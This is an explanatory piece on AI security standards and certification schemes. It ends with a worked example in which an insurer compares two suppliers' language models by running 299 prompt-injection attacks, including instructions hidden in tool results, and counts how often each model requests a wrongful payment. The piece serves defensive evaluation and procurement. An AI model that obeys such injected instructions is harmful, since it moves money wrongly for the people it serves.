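The page's title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The overlays still cover ordinary predictive models, such as a program that screens job applications, and documents issued before the order keep their wording. Readers could confuse the new abbreviation with the existing SP 800-53 code "SI", which refers to the System and Information Integrity family of controls. SI-04, for example, is a control on system monitoring.

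### Who tests and who checks

| Document | Who tests | What | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS-05 in the AICM | Organisations that adopt the AICM | Applications and their AI components, against acceptance criteria | Continuously, as part of the release process | An auditor, if the organisation seeks certification |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and System Operators | Models, applications and systems | Before release and before deployment; after major updates as a recommendation | An assessor, if the firm or its customer appoints one |
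| AI Act, Article 15 | In effect, providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and resistance to attacks such as poisoning and evasion | Throughout the lifecycle, once the article applies | The provider or an outside body before sale, then national authorities |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Organisations that choose to use it | Weaknesses specific to AI, and the effects of changes | When the system changes | Nobody, unless a customer or regulator asks |
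| Overlay for predictive AI (outline) | Organisations that choose to use it | The model and its pipeline, against the organisation's own metrics | At deployment, after significant changes and at intervals | Nobody, unless a customer or regulator asks |

None of these documents sets a maximum attack success rate. That is reasonable, since a rate that is tolerable for a system making 500-euro payments would be far too high for one that controls a power station. But two firms can then meet the same requirement with very different levels of security, so a customer has to ask each firm for its threshold.

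### Paperwork and accountability

Critics of management-system certificates argue that a firm with poor tests can pass if its documents are well written, and that a firm with excellent tests fails if it has no policy manual. Firms then have a reason to spend money on writing instead of testing.

Some features of STAR for AI support this objection. Valid-AI-ted scores written answers, and a supplier can revise them after each failure. If vague answers had a 20 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give an 89 per cent chance of at least one pass. The feedback would probably raise that chance further. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero-to-Hero* (2026), a roadmap to certification, covers preparing engineers for auditors' interviews, which can help them explain real work but also rehearse answers about work that nobody did.

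Defenders of supplier questionnaires can reply that a written answer makes an omission visible and shows who is responsible for it. A supplier that has never tested for data poisoning can stay silent if nobody asks. If it has to answer a published questionnaire, it can only admit the gap, disclose a plan or make a false statement under its own name. A customer can quote that statement in a contract or a complaint.

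When the programme's Level 2 launched, suppliers could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if they documented the gaps, a plan to fix them and a target date. These details tell buyers what is missing and when to ask about it again, but a buyer who sees only the "yes" may wrongly assume that the control is complete.

The reply is convincing only if customers look at more than the certification level. If every buyer asks only whether a supplier has Level 2, suppliers gain nothing from better tests. Even a careful reader can't use a certificate to estimate an attack success rate, because the certification audit did not measure one. The certificate is most useful for what a customer cannot test, such as who can change the supplier's training data.

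### The insurer's choice between two model suppliers

Suppose the insurer wants to replace its language model and has two offers at the same price.

Supplier A has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and STAR for AI Level 2. Its published answer on AIS-05 is "yes", with one documented gap. It does not yet test for instructions hidden in tool results, but it plans to start by 31 March 2027. It refuses to share any test results.

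Supplier B has no certificate and has published only a self-assessment, which does not cover who can alter a finished model. It also sends a report by independent testers who attacked the current version of its model for ten days. The report lists the number of attempts and successes for each method.

The insurer runs its 299 known injection attacks against both models on a copy of the claims assistant, with the filters switched off to compare the models themselves. Model A requests a wrongful payment in 12 attacks and model B in 3. Two attacks work on both models, ten only on A and one only on B. If the models were equally vulnerable, the attacks that work on only one model would split at least this unevenly only about 1 per cent of the time.

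This result supports the objection about paperwork, because the supplier with the certificates has the weaker model. On prompt injection, the insurer should trust its own test over either supplier's documents, because the test used the insurer's invoices and instructions, while supplier B's testers probably attacked a different application.

But the test covers only the current versions. If supplier B releases a new model in February, both its report and the insurer's result will be out of date, whereas supplier A's certificate covers the process that will also produce its next model. The documented gap is useful too, because the insurer can add attacks of that kind to its own set and then ask supplier A on 1 April whether it has started the missing tests.

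The insurer should choose supplier B if the supplier explains who can change its models and agrees in the contract to:

- keep each version available under a fixed name and give 60 days' notice before withdrawing it;
- share its security findings on every new version;
- have an outside auditor check its testing and its control of model changes within a year.

If supplier B refuses, supplier A is the better choice despite its weaker test result. The insurer can add filters against injections it has measured, and its payment code limits the loss from any that get through. But it cannot retest a model after a change that nobody tells it about, and its nightly probe might not detect a subtle change.
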